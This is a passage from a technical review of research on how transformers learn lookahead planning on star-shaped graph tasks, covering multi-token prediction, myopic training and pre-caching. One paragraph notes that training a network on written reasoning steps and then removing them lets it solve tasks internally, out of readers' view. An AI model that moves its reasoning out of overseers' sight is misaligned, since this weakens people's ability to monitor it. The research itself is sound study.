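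Nearer goals, mixed lengths and split trees are stronger evidence. They keep the true tokens in the input and train the network on one next token at a time, so neither teacher forcing nor the cheat can be enough to stop a network from learning the task. They do change the training questions, so Bachmann and Nagarajan's finding still holds for training sets in which every example needs the full trace. But ordinary text mixes easy and hard predictions, and nobody has shown that it lacks the easier practice missing from the path-star task.

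The details of the set-up also matter more than either side's theory suggests. Frydenlund repeated his experiment with nearer goals under conditions more like the original ones, with a fixed training set, 100 possible labels and the goal placed after the edges. Only 3 of 20 trials succeeded, compared with 16 in his own set-up. Hu and colleagues had also tried nearer goals, without success.

Frydenlund's conclusion that subtask decomposition is necessary goes further than his evidence. Ordered edges provide no shorter traces, yet they made the task learnable. So did a change of architecture in his 2024 experiments, where he used an encoder-decoder, a transformer that reads the prompt without a causal mask and then writes the answer with a causal mask. He also showed it each graph with more than one goal, to discourage it from memorising accidental features. Under teacher forcing, it learned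 the task in 1 of 11 trials on graphs with two paths and in 3 of 11 on graphs with three. Every path had five nodes, and every goal was at the end of a path. Decomposition clearly helps, but Frydenlund acknowledges that he cannot explain why a network should need it.

### Graphs memorised in the weights

Plain next-token training also succeeds on the fixed graphs that Noroozizadeh and colleagues had their networks memorise. The network learned the edges from examples in which the prompt is one node and the answer is a neighbour. Training mixed these with examples in which the prompt is a goal and the answer is the whole path from the start. On graphs of up to 10,000 nodes, the network could then write out paths that were not among its training answers.

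In the original task, what the network learns about node 7 in one graph is useless in the next. In a fixed graph, node 7 always has the same neighbors, so training can make the embeddings of the goal and the leading node similar, and the network can use this similarity instead of a chain of lookups. The embeddings developed this similarity even when Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained the network only on single edges. After further training only on leading nodes, the network chose them well for paths it had not seen.

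This finding shows that next-token training can succeed on star-shaped graphs when the graph is in the weights. The original result still stands, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues reproduced it with the graph in the prompt. The new finding is another exception to Frydenlund's rule, because all the paths had the same length and the network could learn the leading node without any of the later targets. For tasks that do require a chain of lookups, Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest training on examples of increasing difficulty or supervising each step. Nagarajan is a co-author, so the two sides now largely agree on this point.

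### Replies from 2026

All the experiments described so far that put the graph in the prompt applied the loss only to the answer. Frydenlund considered this necessary because a random graph is unpredictable. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) applied the loss to the prompt as well, as in pretraining on raw text. Its 12-layer decoders then learned the path-star task under ordinary teacher forcing. With the loss on the answer alone, training was much slower or stalled.

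Trainin and colleagues think that the additional targets push the network to represent the structure of the graph. The edges are random but follow rules. For example, a node that already has an incoming edge cannot receive another, and only the end of a path can be the goal. These targets are hard to see as shorter versions of the trace, so decomposition does not obviously explain this success either.

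Accuracy rose in two jumps. The networks first learned to follow edges, then made little progress for a long time, and finally learned the leading node. Learning the cheat first therefore did not prevent the networks from learning the leading node. But the number of examples required grew steeply with the size of the graph.

Trainin and colleagues compared these decoders with diffusion models, which start from a fully masked answer and can fill in its tokens in any order. The diffusion models filled in the path from the goal back to the start and needed far fewer examples. This advantage disappeared when both kinds of model had to produce only the leading node. But in *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), diffusion models that did not find the backward order early in training could end up guessing, like an autoregressive model.

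Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how long a trace a network can learn without training on easier examples. They trained each network on paths of one length, with the leading node as the only target. An eight-layer transformer learned the task on paths of four nodes, where the trace takes two lookups, but not on paths of five. Adding layers or attention heads made no difference. In the Bachmann and Nagarajan tests discussed here, the shortest paths had five nodes, one more than this small network could learn.

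Much larger models could handle only slightly longer paths. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o could solve paths of six nodes but not seven. GPT-5.4, which Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune, did better than chance on paths of up to eight nodes when the prompt included solved examples and the model wrote no reasoning. Model size helped more with the number of paths than with their length. The small transformer failed on graphs with ten paths of four nodes, while a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters solved them perfectly.

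The method was harder to learn than to use. Models fine-tuned only on shorter paths did better than chance on paths of up to nine nodes, although models trained directly on paths of seven, eight or nine nodes did not. This agrees with Frydenlund's results on nearer goals and mixed lengths, where easier examples helped the network learn a method that it did not learn from hard examples alone. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the backward trace, 20 training updates were enough for paths that require 20 steps of lookahead.

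They find this somewhat reassuring for AI safety, because if models cannot discover long plans internally, they will have to write them down, where people can read them. But training on written steps can also teach a network to work without them. Xu and colleagues trained the small transformer on written traces and then gradually removed the steps. It learned to solve graphs with two paths of seven nodes internally, three nodes more than it had learned on its own.

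## The view that added targets matter more than missing inputs

Teacherless training removes the true answer from the model's input, whereas multi-token prediction keeps it and adds targets, so the model predicts several upcoming tokens from each position instead of one. Networks trained with multi-token prediction can learn to choose the leading node, although they can still use the Clever Hans cheat for the rest of the path. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) argues that, besides disabling the cheat, the added targets give the network's early layers a clearer training signal, which leads the network to trace back from the goal.

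### Several predictions from one position

Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, gave the method its usual form. A single transformer processes the text, and k output heads read its internal states. At position t, the first head predicts the next token, the second head predicts the token after that, and so on. Training minimises the sum, over all positions t, of

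−log P₁(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) − log P₂(xₜ₊₂ | x₁, …, xₜ) − … − log Pₖ(xₜ₊ₖ | x₁, …, xₜ),

where Pᵢ is the prediction of the i-th head. With k = 1, this is teacher forcing. After training, the model can generate text with the first head alone.

In the running example, three heads would have these targets:

| Newest input | First head | Second head | Third head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (end of the prompt) | 4 | 9 | 2 |
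| 4 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| 9 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | – |
| 6 | 7 | – | – |

The first head has the same targets as under teacher forcing. The top row contains the first three targets of teacherless training, and with five heads it would contain all five. The loss for that row is

−log P₁(r₁ | p) − log P₂(r₂ | p) − … − log Pₖ(rₖ | p),

so the heads must predict the first k answer tokens with none of them revealed. The teacherless loss for these tokens also has dummies to the right of the bar, but they carry no information. The best possible loss on these k tokens is therefore the same under both methods. Multi-token prediction then adds the other rows, where the input contains part of the true answer.

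Teacherless training and multi-token prediction differ in where the computation happens. A teacherless model has a separate position for each target and can spread the computation of the path over those positions. In multi-token prediction, every head starts from the state at one position, so that state has to carry information about several tokens. Gloeckle and colleagues used a transformer layer for each head, which can do some of the remaining computation, while Huang and colleagues used linear heads, which can only read out what the state already contains.

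They also differ in how the trained model generates its answer. The heads predict their tokens independently, so they could produce the same invalid mixtures as a teacherless model when a prompt has several valid answers. Generating with the first head alone avoids this because the model receives each token as input before predicting the next.

The added targets also provide practice on shorter traces, since later nodes take fewer lookups from the goal. Even two heads provide some of this practice, because the second head's targets get closer to the goal as the answer goes on. If Frydenlund is right that networks need to practice parts of the trace, then multi-token prediction should help too.

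Gloeckle and colleagues suggested that the benefit comes from giving hard choices more weight. If a network cannot choose between the two paths, teacher forcing penalises it only once, for the 9. With two heads, the penalty applies three times, because both heads have to predict the 9 and the second head also has to predict the 2 before the 9 appears in the input. In general, training with k heads counts a hard choice k(k + 1)/2 times and an easy token k times. But extra weight cannot be the whole explanation on path-star graphs, because networks trained on the leading node alone still guess.

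*Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (Gerontopoulos, Gidaris and Komodakis, 2025) replaced the extra heads with registers, special tokens that are closer to dummy tokens and are inserted after the true tokens of the answer. Each register predicts the token d steps ahead, where d is chosen at random and indicated by the register's position number. Registers can attend to the true tokens before them, but the true tokens cannot attend to registers, so the trained model works without them. GPT-2 Large learned path-star graphs of several sizes this way. Dummy tokens can therefore teach lookahead even when they are added to the true tokens instead of replacing them.

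### Star graphs, trees and puzzles

Huang and colleagues trained transformers with different numbers of heads and always generated the answer with the first head. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, a network with 16 million parameters and two heads reached 100% accuracy after training on 500,000 examples. With one head, accuracy stayed at 50% however many examples they used.

Huang and colleagues then tested binary trees, in which every node on the way to the goal branches in two. Each step of the answer now involves a choice, so the model can no longer find the next node just by following an edge from the last true one. Next-token training improved with more data or a larger network, but multi-token training still did better in most settings, especially with limited data or small networks. They conclude that the advantage of multi-token training does not come only from disabling the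 cheat.

The result supports that conclusion, but it does not show that added targets matter more than missing inputs. In a tree, the second head still has to predict a node without the node before it as input. Trees also contain easy choices close to the goal, which may be why next-token training makes progress on them. Some of that progress may be memorisation rather than planning. Huang and colleagues point out that a fixed tree shape allows only a finite number of problems, and that a large network with enough examples might memorise them all.

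They also tested two puzzles. In Countdown, the network has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 19 from 11, 14, 40 and 97 with (97 − 40) / (14 − 11). In 3-SAT, it has to assign "true" or "false" to variables to meet a list of conditions, each with three ways to satisfy it. The 3-SAT problems had 7 variables and 45 conditions. A random assignment would meet 45 random conditions only about 0.25% of the time.

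| Number of heads | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown accuracy (%) | 60.3 | 60.4 | 63.2 | 62.1 | 62.8 | 63.2 | 64.9 |
| 3-SAT accuracy (%) | 10.4 | 28.2 | 69.5 | 63.1 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 87.5 |

The gain on Countdown is small, and a second head made almost no difference. Each score is the best that network reached during training.

The gain on 3-SAT is very large, and practice on shorter steps does not obviously explain it. The last variable can be as hard to determine from the prompt alone as the first, since each may depend on all the conditions. Teacher forcing makes the later values much easier to predict. When the network predicts the seventh, the six true values in its input leave only two assignments to check. The added heads have to predict values with fewer of the others in the input, so the network may learn more from each problem. That would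 matter in this experiment, which used only 50,000 training problems.

### How a second head can train the first layer

To explain how added targets help, Huang and colleagues analysed a graph with two paths of three nodes, where finding the leading node takes one lookup. One of their inputs is

3 7 6 0 7 2 3 6 0 3.

The first eight tokens are the edges 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6. The ninth token is the goal, 0, and the tenth is the start, 3. The correct path is 3 6 0, so the network should output 6 next.

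The network has two attention layers. Let A(t, s) be the weight that position t gives to position s in the first layer, and let B(t, s) be the same for the second layer. At the last position, the two heads give a token x the probabilities

P₂(x) = sum of A(10, s) over all positions s that contain x,

P₁(x) = B(10, 1) × a₁(x) + … + B(10, 10) × a₁₀(x),

where aₜ(x) is the total weight that position t gives to copies of x in the first layer.

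B does not appear in the formula for P₂, so the second head's loss trains the first layer directly, whatever state the second layer is in. Huang and colleagues call this gradient decoupling. The first head's signal can reach the first layer only through the second layer.

Theorem 1 describes a solution, which they call the reverse reasoning circuit:

A(10, 9) = 1, A(4, 3) = 1, B(10, 4) = 1.

In the first layer, the last position copies the goal, 0, from the position before it, and position 4, which holds the 0 in the edge list, copies the 6 from position 3. The second layer then matches the goal to the 0 at position 4 and outputs the 6 stored there. The theorem states that, at this solution, the first head's loss on the leading node and the second head's loss on the goal both have zero gradient.

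Real attention weights only approach 1. If the first layer gives the preceding position a score of γ and every other position a score of 0, then

A(10, 9) = e^γ / (e^γ + 9).

This is 0.10 for γ = 0, 0.45 for γ = 2, 0.94 for γ = 5 and 0.997 for γ = 8. The second layer also needs a negative score for position 9, because the goal appears there too.

Theorem 2 shows that training in two stages leads to this solution. The first stage uses only the second head's loss, whose target is the goal. At the start, every weight A(10, s) is 0.1. The goal, 0, appears at positions 4 and 9, so P₂(0) is 0.2, and more attention to either position would raise it. Position 9 contains the goal in every example, but the position of the edge that ends at the goal varies. Over many examples, the last position therefore learns to attend to position 9.

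The proof assumes that attention scores in this layer depend only on the distance between two positions. Training therefore makes every position attend to the one before it, and A(t, t − 1) approaches 1 for all t ≥ 2. So position 4 retrieves the 6, although no target required it to.

The second stage freezes the first layer and trains the second layer on the leading node alone. The second layer learns to look for the node that the first layer fetched, and B(10, 4) approaches 1. Because this stage is ordinary next-token training, the added target is needed in this model only to train the first layer.

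Theorem 3 explains why next-token training does not prepare that layer by itself. At first, the second layer spreads its attention evenly, so P₁ is an average of what all ten positions have fetched. The easiest way to raise the probability of 6 is to attend to places in the edge list where the leading node might be, and position 9 is never one of them. The gradient therefore lowers the score for the preceding position, about twice as strongly as it raises the score for each greater distance. Attending to the goal helps predict the leading node only after the second layer has learned how to use it.

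Small two-layer networks behaved as the theorems suggest. They learned the task and attended to the goal with two heads, but did neither with one. However, Theorem 3 covers only the first training step, starting with all attention scores at zero, and does not rule out a later change in direction. Larger networks can find such solutions without added targets, at least on short paths, as Xu and colleagues' eight-layer transformer did on four-node paths.

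Gloeckle and colleagues found a related effect in small models trained on children's stories. A second target helped models with up to 30 million parameters form induction heads, which rely on copying the previous token as a first step, but the advantage was gone at 100 million. Larger models may therefore learn to pass information between positions without a second target.

*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) gives a rival proof that once a network has perfected the cheat, learning the correct path is at least as hard as learning parity. This places the difficulty later in training than Theorem 3 does, where the gradient points the wrong way from the first step, before the network has learned to cheat. Theorem 3's calculation uses only the loss on the leading node, so it fits better with the failure of networks that trained on that node alone and had no cheat to learn.

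### From three nodes to five

The theory explains less about five-node paths, where Huang and colleagues first showed that a second head helps. On a three-node path, the second target is the goal, which the head can copy from the prompt. But in the five-node path 4 9 2 6 7, the second target after the 4 is the 2. Finding it takes two lookups, and the circuit in Theorem 1 makes only one.

The circuit also fails to finish the path. When the newest token is the revealed 6, the first layer still fetches the goal, and the network outputs 6 again instead of 0. Huang and colleagues state that this error produces almost no gradient, but by their calculation its loss grows in proportion to γ, so training on that loss would push γ back down. Theorem 2 avoids this problem by leaving the loss out of both stages.

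Gradient decoupling is also partly built into the model. Huang and colleagues made the second head read only the first layer because small trained networks had developed that structure. In standard multi-token models, all heads read the top of the shared network, so their gradients pass through every layer below.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the idea holds in a standard transformer by training one with eight layers on a million graphs, each with five paths of five nodes. With one attention head, it reached 97% accuracy on the training graphs but only 20% on new ones, which is no better than guessing. With three heads, it reached 100% on both. When predicting the leading node, the one-head network attended mainly to the start, in layers 7 and 8, while the three-head network attended strongly to the goal, mostly in layers 3 and 4. Copying a target cannot explain this attention to the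 goal, because the goal is four tokens after the start and so was not among the three targets at that position. The pattern is consistent with a backward trace, but Huang and colleagues did not confirm this by altering the network's internal states, which Brinkmann and colleagues had done for trees.

### Added targets on a memorised graph

*Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports a different benefit on a different task. The network learns one graph of 100 nodes in its weights, and the prompt contains only a start and a goal. It trains on every edge and on paths for 10% of the connected pairs. For many of the remaining pairs, it has to combine pieces of different training paths. Next-token training is poor at teaching this. A network trained that way may see paths from A to B and from B to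 C but not learn that A can reach C.

In their simplified one-layer model, the score for moving from node i to node m on the way to goal j is

M(i, m) + V(j, m).

M learns which edges exist, and V learns which nodes can reach the goal. To predict the node after next, the model multiplies the scores from M and V by another matrix, T. The paper's first theorem shows how errors in the second prediction train T to encode the edges of the graph.

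Their second theorem shows how T then improves V. Suppose a training path to j goes through i, k and k′ in that order, and the model gives k′ too low a probability as the second node ahead. The gradient raises V(j, m) for every node m that has an edge to k′ according to T, even if m is not on the path. This is correct, because m can reach j through k′. But the gradient also raises M(i, m), and there may be no edge from i to m. The second target therefore teaches the model some false edges along with new connections.

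The weights of a trained model showed both effects. When Zhong and colleagues fixed T to the true edges, the entries of V averaged 0.63 for connections seen in training, 0.34 for the new ones the theory predicts, and about zero for the rest. In M, false edges averaged 0.16 and true edges averaged 1.90.

A second head modestly raised accuracy on pairs that required combining several pieces, from 63.8% to 66.4%, and on the hardest pairs, from 30.8% to 36.1%. Accuracy fell slightly on easier pairs, and overall accuracy fell from 89.3% to 88.7%. On Blocksworld, a classic puzzle about restacking blocks, two parallel heads did worse than one at every training set size.

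Zhong and colleagues got better results when, during training, they added the embedding of the true next token to the state from which the model predicts the token after it. Accuracy rose to 69.5% on the pairs that required combining several pieces and to 91.7% overall. In this task, an added target helps even when the model is given the true token before that target.

In both analyses, a second target trains a part of the network that next-token prediction trains badly. In Huang and colleagues' model, that part finds the goal in the prompt, while in Zhong and colleagues' model it stores which nodes can reach the goal. Huang and colleagues object that the earlier analysis by Zhong and colleagues is largely qualitative and does not formally compare the two training methods. That analysis also studies a graph stored in the weights, so it provides little evidence about tracing a new graph from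 a prompt.

### Separating added targets from missing inputs

Parallel heads both add targets and withhold inputs, because each added target must be predicted without some of the tokens before it. Teacherless training is one way to separate the two changes, since it withholds inputs without adding targets. Its mixed results show that withholding inputs can be enough but does not work reliably.

The opposite test is to add targets without withholding inputs. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses extra heads of this kind in its V3 model. The heads form a chain, and each one also receives the true tokens that come before its target. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji compared them with ordinary parallel heads in small transformers trained on 300,000 graphs. The table gives accuracy in percent:

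| Graph | One head | Two heads, tokens hidden | Four heads, tokens hidden | Two heads, tokens shown | Four heads, tokens shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 paths of 3 nodes | 33.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 paths of 3 nodes | 19.5 | 19.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 paths of 5 nodes | 32.5 | 59.0 | 100 | 32.5 | 33.6 |
| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 19.5 | 19.2 | 19.3 |

On three paths of five nodes each, four heads solved the task when the tokens before their targets were hidden but did no better than chance when those tokens were shown. This is the clearest evidence that added targets are not enough by themselves. On three-node paths, the added targets helped even when the true tokens were shown. The second target is the goal in that case, so the result fits the theory of Huang and colleagues. Neither explanation predicts that two heads would solve five paths of three nodes only when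 the tokens were shown.

*Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (Ahn, Lamb and Langford, 2025) explains why DeepSeek's heads may not train the main network to look ahead. Each of these heads can attend to the whole prompt, so once 9 is revealed it can find the edge 9→2 there, and the main network doesn't have to compute anything in advance. The head that Ahn and colleagues add also receives the true tokens, but it can combine them only with the main network's state at a single position. It can therefore predict 2 from the state at the start node only if that state already contains information about the path.

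With this design, a six-layer network solved graphs with two paths of 5 or 10 nodes and with five paths of 5 nodes. Ordinary parallel heads solved only the first of these. Revealing a true token is therefore not always harmful, but it seems to do harm when the network can use the token to predict the next target without first computing anything about the path.

None of these experiments shows which of the added targets matters. Ahn and colleagues chose the number of targets so that the network had to predict everything from the start node to the goal, and *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) follows the same rule. The benefit could come from the nodes in between, which provide practice on shorter traces, or from the goal, which directs the early layers to the right place in the prompt. To test this, one could keep teacher forcing but add the goal as a single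 extra target at the position that predicts the leading node. Because the prompt already contains the goal, this target would not require the network to predict any hidden part of the path. If networks then learned paths of five nodes, the signal to the early layers would be enough. If they still guessed the leading node, they would need the nodes in between as targets too.

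## The view that ordinary next-token training already rewards preparation for later tokens

Teacher forcing scores one token at a time, but each token's loss also trains the computation at earlier positions. Later positions attend to the internal states at earlier ones, so if a different early state would have improved a later prediction, training adjusts the parameters toward producing it. A model can therefore learn to prepare for later tokens without hidden inputs or added targets. Researchers disagree about how much language models do this.

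### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Let ℓⱼ be the loss on the token predicted at position j. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, but suppose for the sake of bookkeeping that position i has its own copy, θᵢ. Because of the causal mask, ℓⱼ depends only on the copies θ₁ to θⱼ. With three positions, the gradient, which determines how training changes the parameters, is the sum of six parts:

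| | From ℓ₁ | From ℓ₂ | From ℓ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to θ₁ | own loss | later loss | later loss |
| Change to θ₂ | none | own loss | later loss |
| Change to θ₃ | none | none | own loss |

The three parts that come from later losses can reward work that is useless at the position where it happens. In the sentence "Paris, where she was born, is the capital of France," the token after "Paris" is a comma, and knowing the country hardly helps to predict it. But the position that predicts "France" can use the country if the model has already looked it up at "Paris", so the loss at that later position rewards the earlier lookup.

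Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, define pre-caching as computing a feature at one position because it will help at later ones, even if it is irrelevant to predicting the next token. Their alternative hypothesis, breadcrumbs, is that the features that best predict the next token happen to be the ones that later positions need. For example, recognising "Paris" as a city helps to predict the next token, and a later position can use the same feature to find the country. Under either hypothesis, the state at an early position can contain information about a later token, so finding such information does not show which is right.

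### Training without the later losses

To separate the two, Wu and colleagues trained models using only the "own loss" parts of the gradient. Under this myopic training, later positions still attend to earlier states, but their losses no longer affect how the model computes those states. In the ideal case, the resulting parameters θ̃ satisfy

θ̃ minimises, over θ, the sum of ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ) over all positions i,

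where the last argument is the copy used at position i and the others are the copies used before it. Each position thus does whatever is best for its own prediction, given the states that earlier positions have left. Wu and colleagues proved that myopic training converges to such a solution, under convexity conditions that neural networks do not meet. The myopia gap is the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best model overall. According to the breadcrumbs hypothesis, this gap is small.

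They first built a task on which the gap should be large. At each step n, the network receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. If the switch is 0, the correct output is xₙ. If it is 1, the correct output is

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀).

The network doesn't need sin(10xₙ) at step n. But if every step computes its own sine in the first layer, a later step only has to add ten stored values in the second layer. Without pre-caching, the second layer has to approximate a function of ten variables.

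The table gives the loss of two-layer transformers, divided by p. A network that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

| p | Normal training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 1.26 |

The normal networks learned to pre-cache even at p = 0.01, where about 90% of the sines are never used. To confirm this, Wu and colleagues trained linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of a network's internal values, and recovered sin(10xₙ) from the first layer's output at step n. A linear probe could not have computed the sine from xₙ itself, because the correlation between the two is practically zero.

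### How much language models lose

The gap was much smaller on natural language. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. Its loss was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not attend to earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. The myopic model did better than the normal model at the start of a passage, where there is little earlier preparation to draw on, and fell behind as the passage went on.

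The gap could be small even if the normal model lost a lot of accuracy on present tokens, as long as it gained slightly more on later ones. To check for this, Wu and colleagues trained another network that took its earlier states from the frozen normal model and only had to make its own predictions. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the normal model's. Preparing for later tokens therefore seems to make a model of this size only slightly less accurate on present ones.

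Wu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters on ten million sequences of 64 tokens. From 70 million parameters upward, larger models lost more from myopic training, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that larger models pre-cache more. But the models had already had normal training, so part of this difference may come from the difficulty of replacing pre-cached features that the larger models already relied on. In the original training of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the part of the gradient from each position's own loss was consistently larger than the part from later losses.

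Arithmetic gave clearer signs of pre-caching. Wu and colleagues trained networks to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to a length of either five or ten. With the longer padding, a normally trained network multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time. The longer padding improved normal training but cut the accuracy of myopic training on such pairs from 39% to 5%. A padding zero is trivial to predict, so the network can use the computation at that position to work on the product, but only the losses on later tokens reward this. The longer input may also have made it harder for the myopic network to attend to the right digits.

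### Parameters shared between positions

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third way for a feature to arise, which they call circuit sharing. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out one computation. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a circuit that is useful at one position also runs at others. For example, in "She lives in Paris, France", the model needs to look up the country at the comma to predict the next word. It may then also look up the country at the comma in "Paris, where she was born", although the next word there is "where".

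Their method splits the gradient around one internal state r, at position i and in a chosen layer. Let sⱼ be the same loss as ℓⱼ, computed with r held constant so that no gradient passes through it. The three parts are:

- direct = ∇ℓᵢ − ∇sᵢ
- pre-cached = the sum of (∇ℓⱼ − ∇sⱼ) over all j ≠ i
- shared = the sum of ∇sⱼ over all j

The direct part contains the effect of r on the prediction at its own position, and the pre-cached part contains its effect on predictions at later positions. Earlier positions contribute nothing to the pre-cached part because the causal mask prevents them from reading r. The shared part contains everything that does not pass through r. Adding the three parts cancels the s terms and leaves the full gradient.

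Myopic training removes the pre-cached part but not circuit sharing, so a small myopia gap does not prove that every feature helps the prediction at its own position. To remove sharing, Rofin and colleagues used one set of parameters before a chosen position and another from that position on.

They also measured how much each part contributed to a feature. Here a feature is a direction w in the internal state, and its value is the product w·r. If θ* are the parameters at the end of training, the feature's distance from its final form is

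R = ½ (w·r(θ) − w·r(θ*))².

Rofin and colleagues trained each network once to find θ* and w, then repeated the run with the same starting values and data. They calculated how far each part of the gradient moved R towards zero at each step, then added up the results.

### A task that needs pre-caching

In a toy task called Conditioned Majority, the network reads ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three and must output the token that most often followed "A". For example, if "B" followed "A" twice and "C" followed it once, the answer is "B". If there is a tie, any of the tied tokens is correct.

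One solution uses two layers. The first marks every position immediately after an "A", and the second counts the tokens at the marked positions. The ten input tokens are random, so the marks do not help to predict them and become useful only when the answer begins.

With or without shared parameters between input and output positions, normally trained networks got the first answer token right at least 99% of the time, and myopic networks reached 76%. The myopic networks had learned something, but Rofin and colleagues conclude that the two-layer circuit cannot develop without pre-caching. Myopic networks did well on an easier version of the task, in which the answer is the most common token overall and one layer of attention is enough.

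Pre-caching clearly produced the marks in the networks with separate parameters for input and output positions. The networks that shared parameters between these positions showed no clear pattern, and Rofin and colleagues suspect that these networks had learned a less robust shortcut.

### Board positions that do not affect the next move

Othello is a less artificial case. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 64-square board, and a network learns to predict legal moves from the moves so far. Earlier research had found that such networks represent the state of the board, but are unreliable on details that don't affect the next move. Rofin and colleagues called an occupied square useful if changing the owner of its piece would change which moves are legal, and useless otherwise.

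The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how much each part contributed to the network's representation of these squares. A positive number means the part helped form the representation.

| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For useless squares, the direct contribution is indistinguishable from zero, but the contributions from pre-caching and circuit sharing are positive. This explains why the network represents these squares, though less well than useful ones. Circuit sharing seems to matter more than pre-caching here. A square that is irrelevant now is often relevant at another point in a game, and the same parameters have to track it in both cases. The results come from one trained network and cover only the 16 central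 squares.

### Children's stories

Rofin and colleagues then trained small four-layer language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The average loss over ten runs was 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. They conclude that coherent text generation requires pre-caching.

The gap of 0.76 is about six times the gap Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2, although these models are much smaller. The two gaps don't directly measure the same quantity, because the studies differ in their text, length of training, and method of blocking gradients. In Wu and colleagues' method, a later loss can still train the weights that turn an earlier state into something attention can read. Rofin and colleagues describe a stricter method that blocks this too, so their myopic models may also have had more trouble learning to read earlier states.

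Simple grammar did not depend on pre-caching. Probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from both kinds of model, and the direct part of the gradient contributed far more to these features than the pre-cached part. The exception was a feature for how far into the story a token came, to which pre-caching contributed more than direct learning in the middle layers.

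### Later use without visible lookahead

Repeating the training of a large model is too expensive, so Rofin and colleagues used a different method on Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. They took about 14,600 features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into components, many of which are active on a recognisable kind of text. They removed one feature at a time at a single position and measured how much the model's later predictions changed. If d₁ is the change in the prediction of the next token, d₂ the change for the token after it, and so on, the score is

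Q = (d₂ + d₃ + …) / d₁.

A high score means the feature mainly serves later positions. Near the trained model, Q approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence, but it does not cover earlier stages of training. Many features with extreme scores, high or low, involved code or text structure. One feature for class and method definitions in programs scored above 13,000, while one for references to scripts and stylesheets in web pages scored 0.002.

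If pre-caching explains why future tokens can be decoded from the present state, a decoder for those tokens should rely on features with a high Q. Rofin and colleagues trained linear decoders to predict tokens up to five positions further ahead, and measured how closely each feature matched the directions the decoders used. This match correlated negatively with Q at every distance, so features that served later positions contributed less to decoding future tokens than direct features did.

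They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. They think future tokens are readable because neighboring predictions need similar features, not because the model is implicitly planning. Their explanation is compatible with the TinyStories result, because a model can prepare something useful for a later position without predicting the token that will appear there. In Conditioned Majority, for example, a mark recording that the preceding token is A is essential to the answer, but a single mark does not determine the answer.

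That example also shows that the decoder can miss pre-cached features, because it looks for features that point to a particular token, while a pre-cached feature may be one that the model combines with others later. A linear decoder can miss a token even when the state fully determines it. Suppose a state has two independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no, and a later word is "left" if they agree and "right" if they differ. The two features together determine the word, but neither is informative alone, so the best a linear decoder can do is give each word a probability of one half.

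A decoder trained on average text can also miss planning that happens only occasionally. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that linear probes on general text became less accurate the further ahead they predicted. At eight tokens ahead, they did no better than a baseline that uses only token frequency, in any layer of the three models tested. The paper uses this result as a control for its tests on rhymes, where there is a specific later word to prepare.

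More powerful decoders may not settle whether a model plans ahead. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) used two-layer nonlinear probes on a model trained on an artificial grammar. These probes can do anything a linear probe can, and could also solve the "left" and "right" example. The results on long-range planning were still inconclusive. The evidence from Gemma 2 therefore counts against the idea that pre-caching explains most of what linear decoders can read, but it is much weaker evidence that the model does not plan.

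### Whether the two jobs compete

If the same internal state has to predict the next token and prepare for later ones, the two tasks may interfere with each other. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, tested this by inserting a dummy token after every true token. The model predicts the next token at the dummy, and only later positions within a short distance (64 tokens in the main experiments) can read the dummy's internal state. The state at the true token remains available and can specialise in preparing for later tokens.

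This lowered the loss at all five model sizes tested, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.7 billion. Accuracy on five standard benchmarks rose by 2 to 3 percentage points on average. Generating text was only 6 to 10% slower, but a training step could take up to twice as long.

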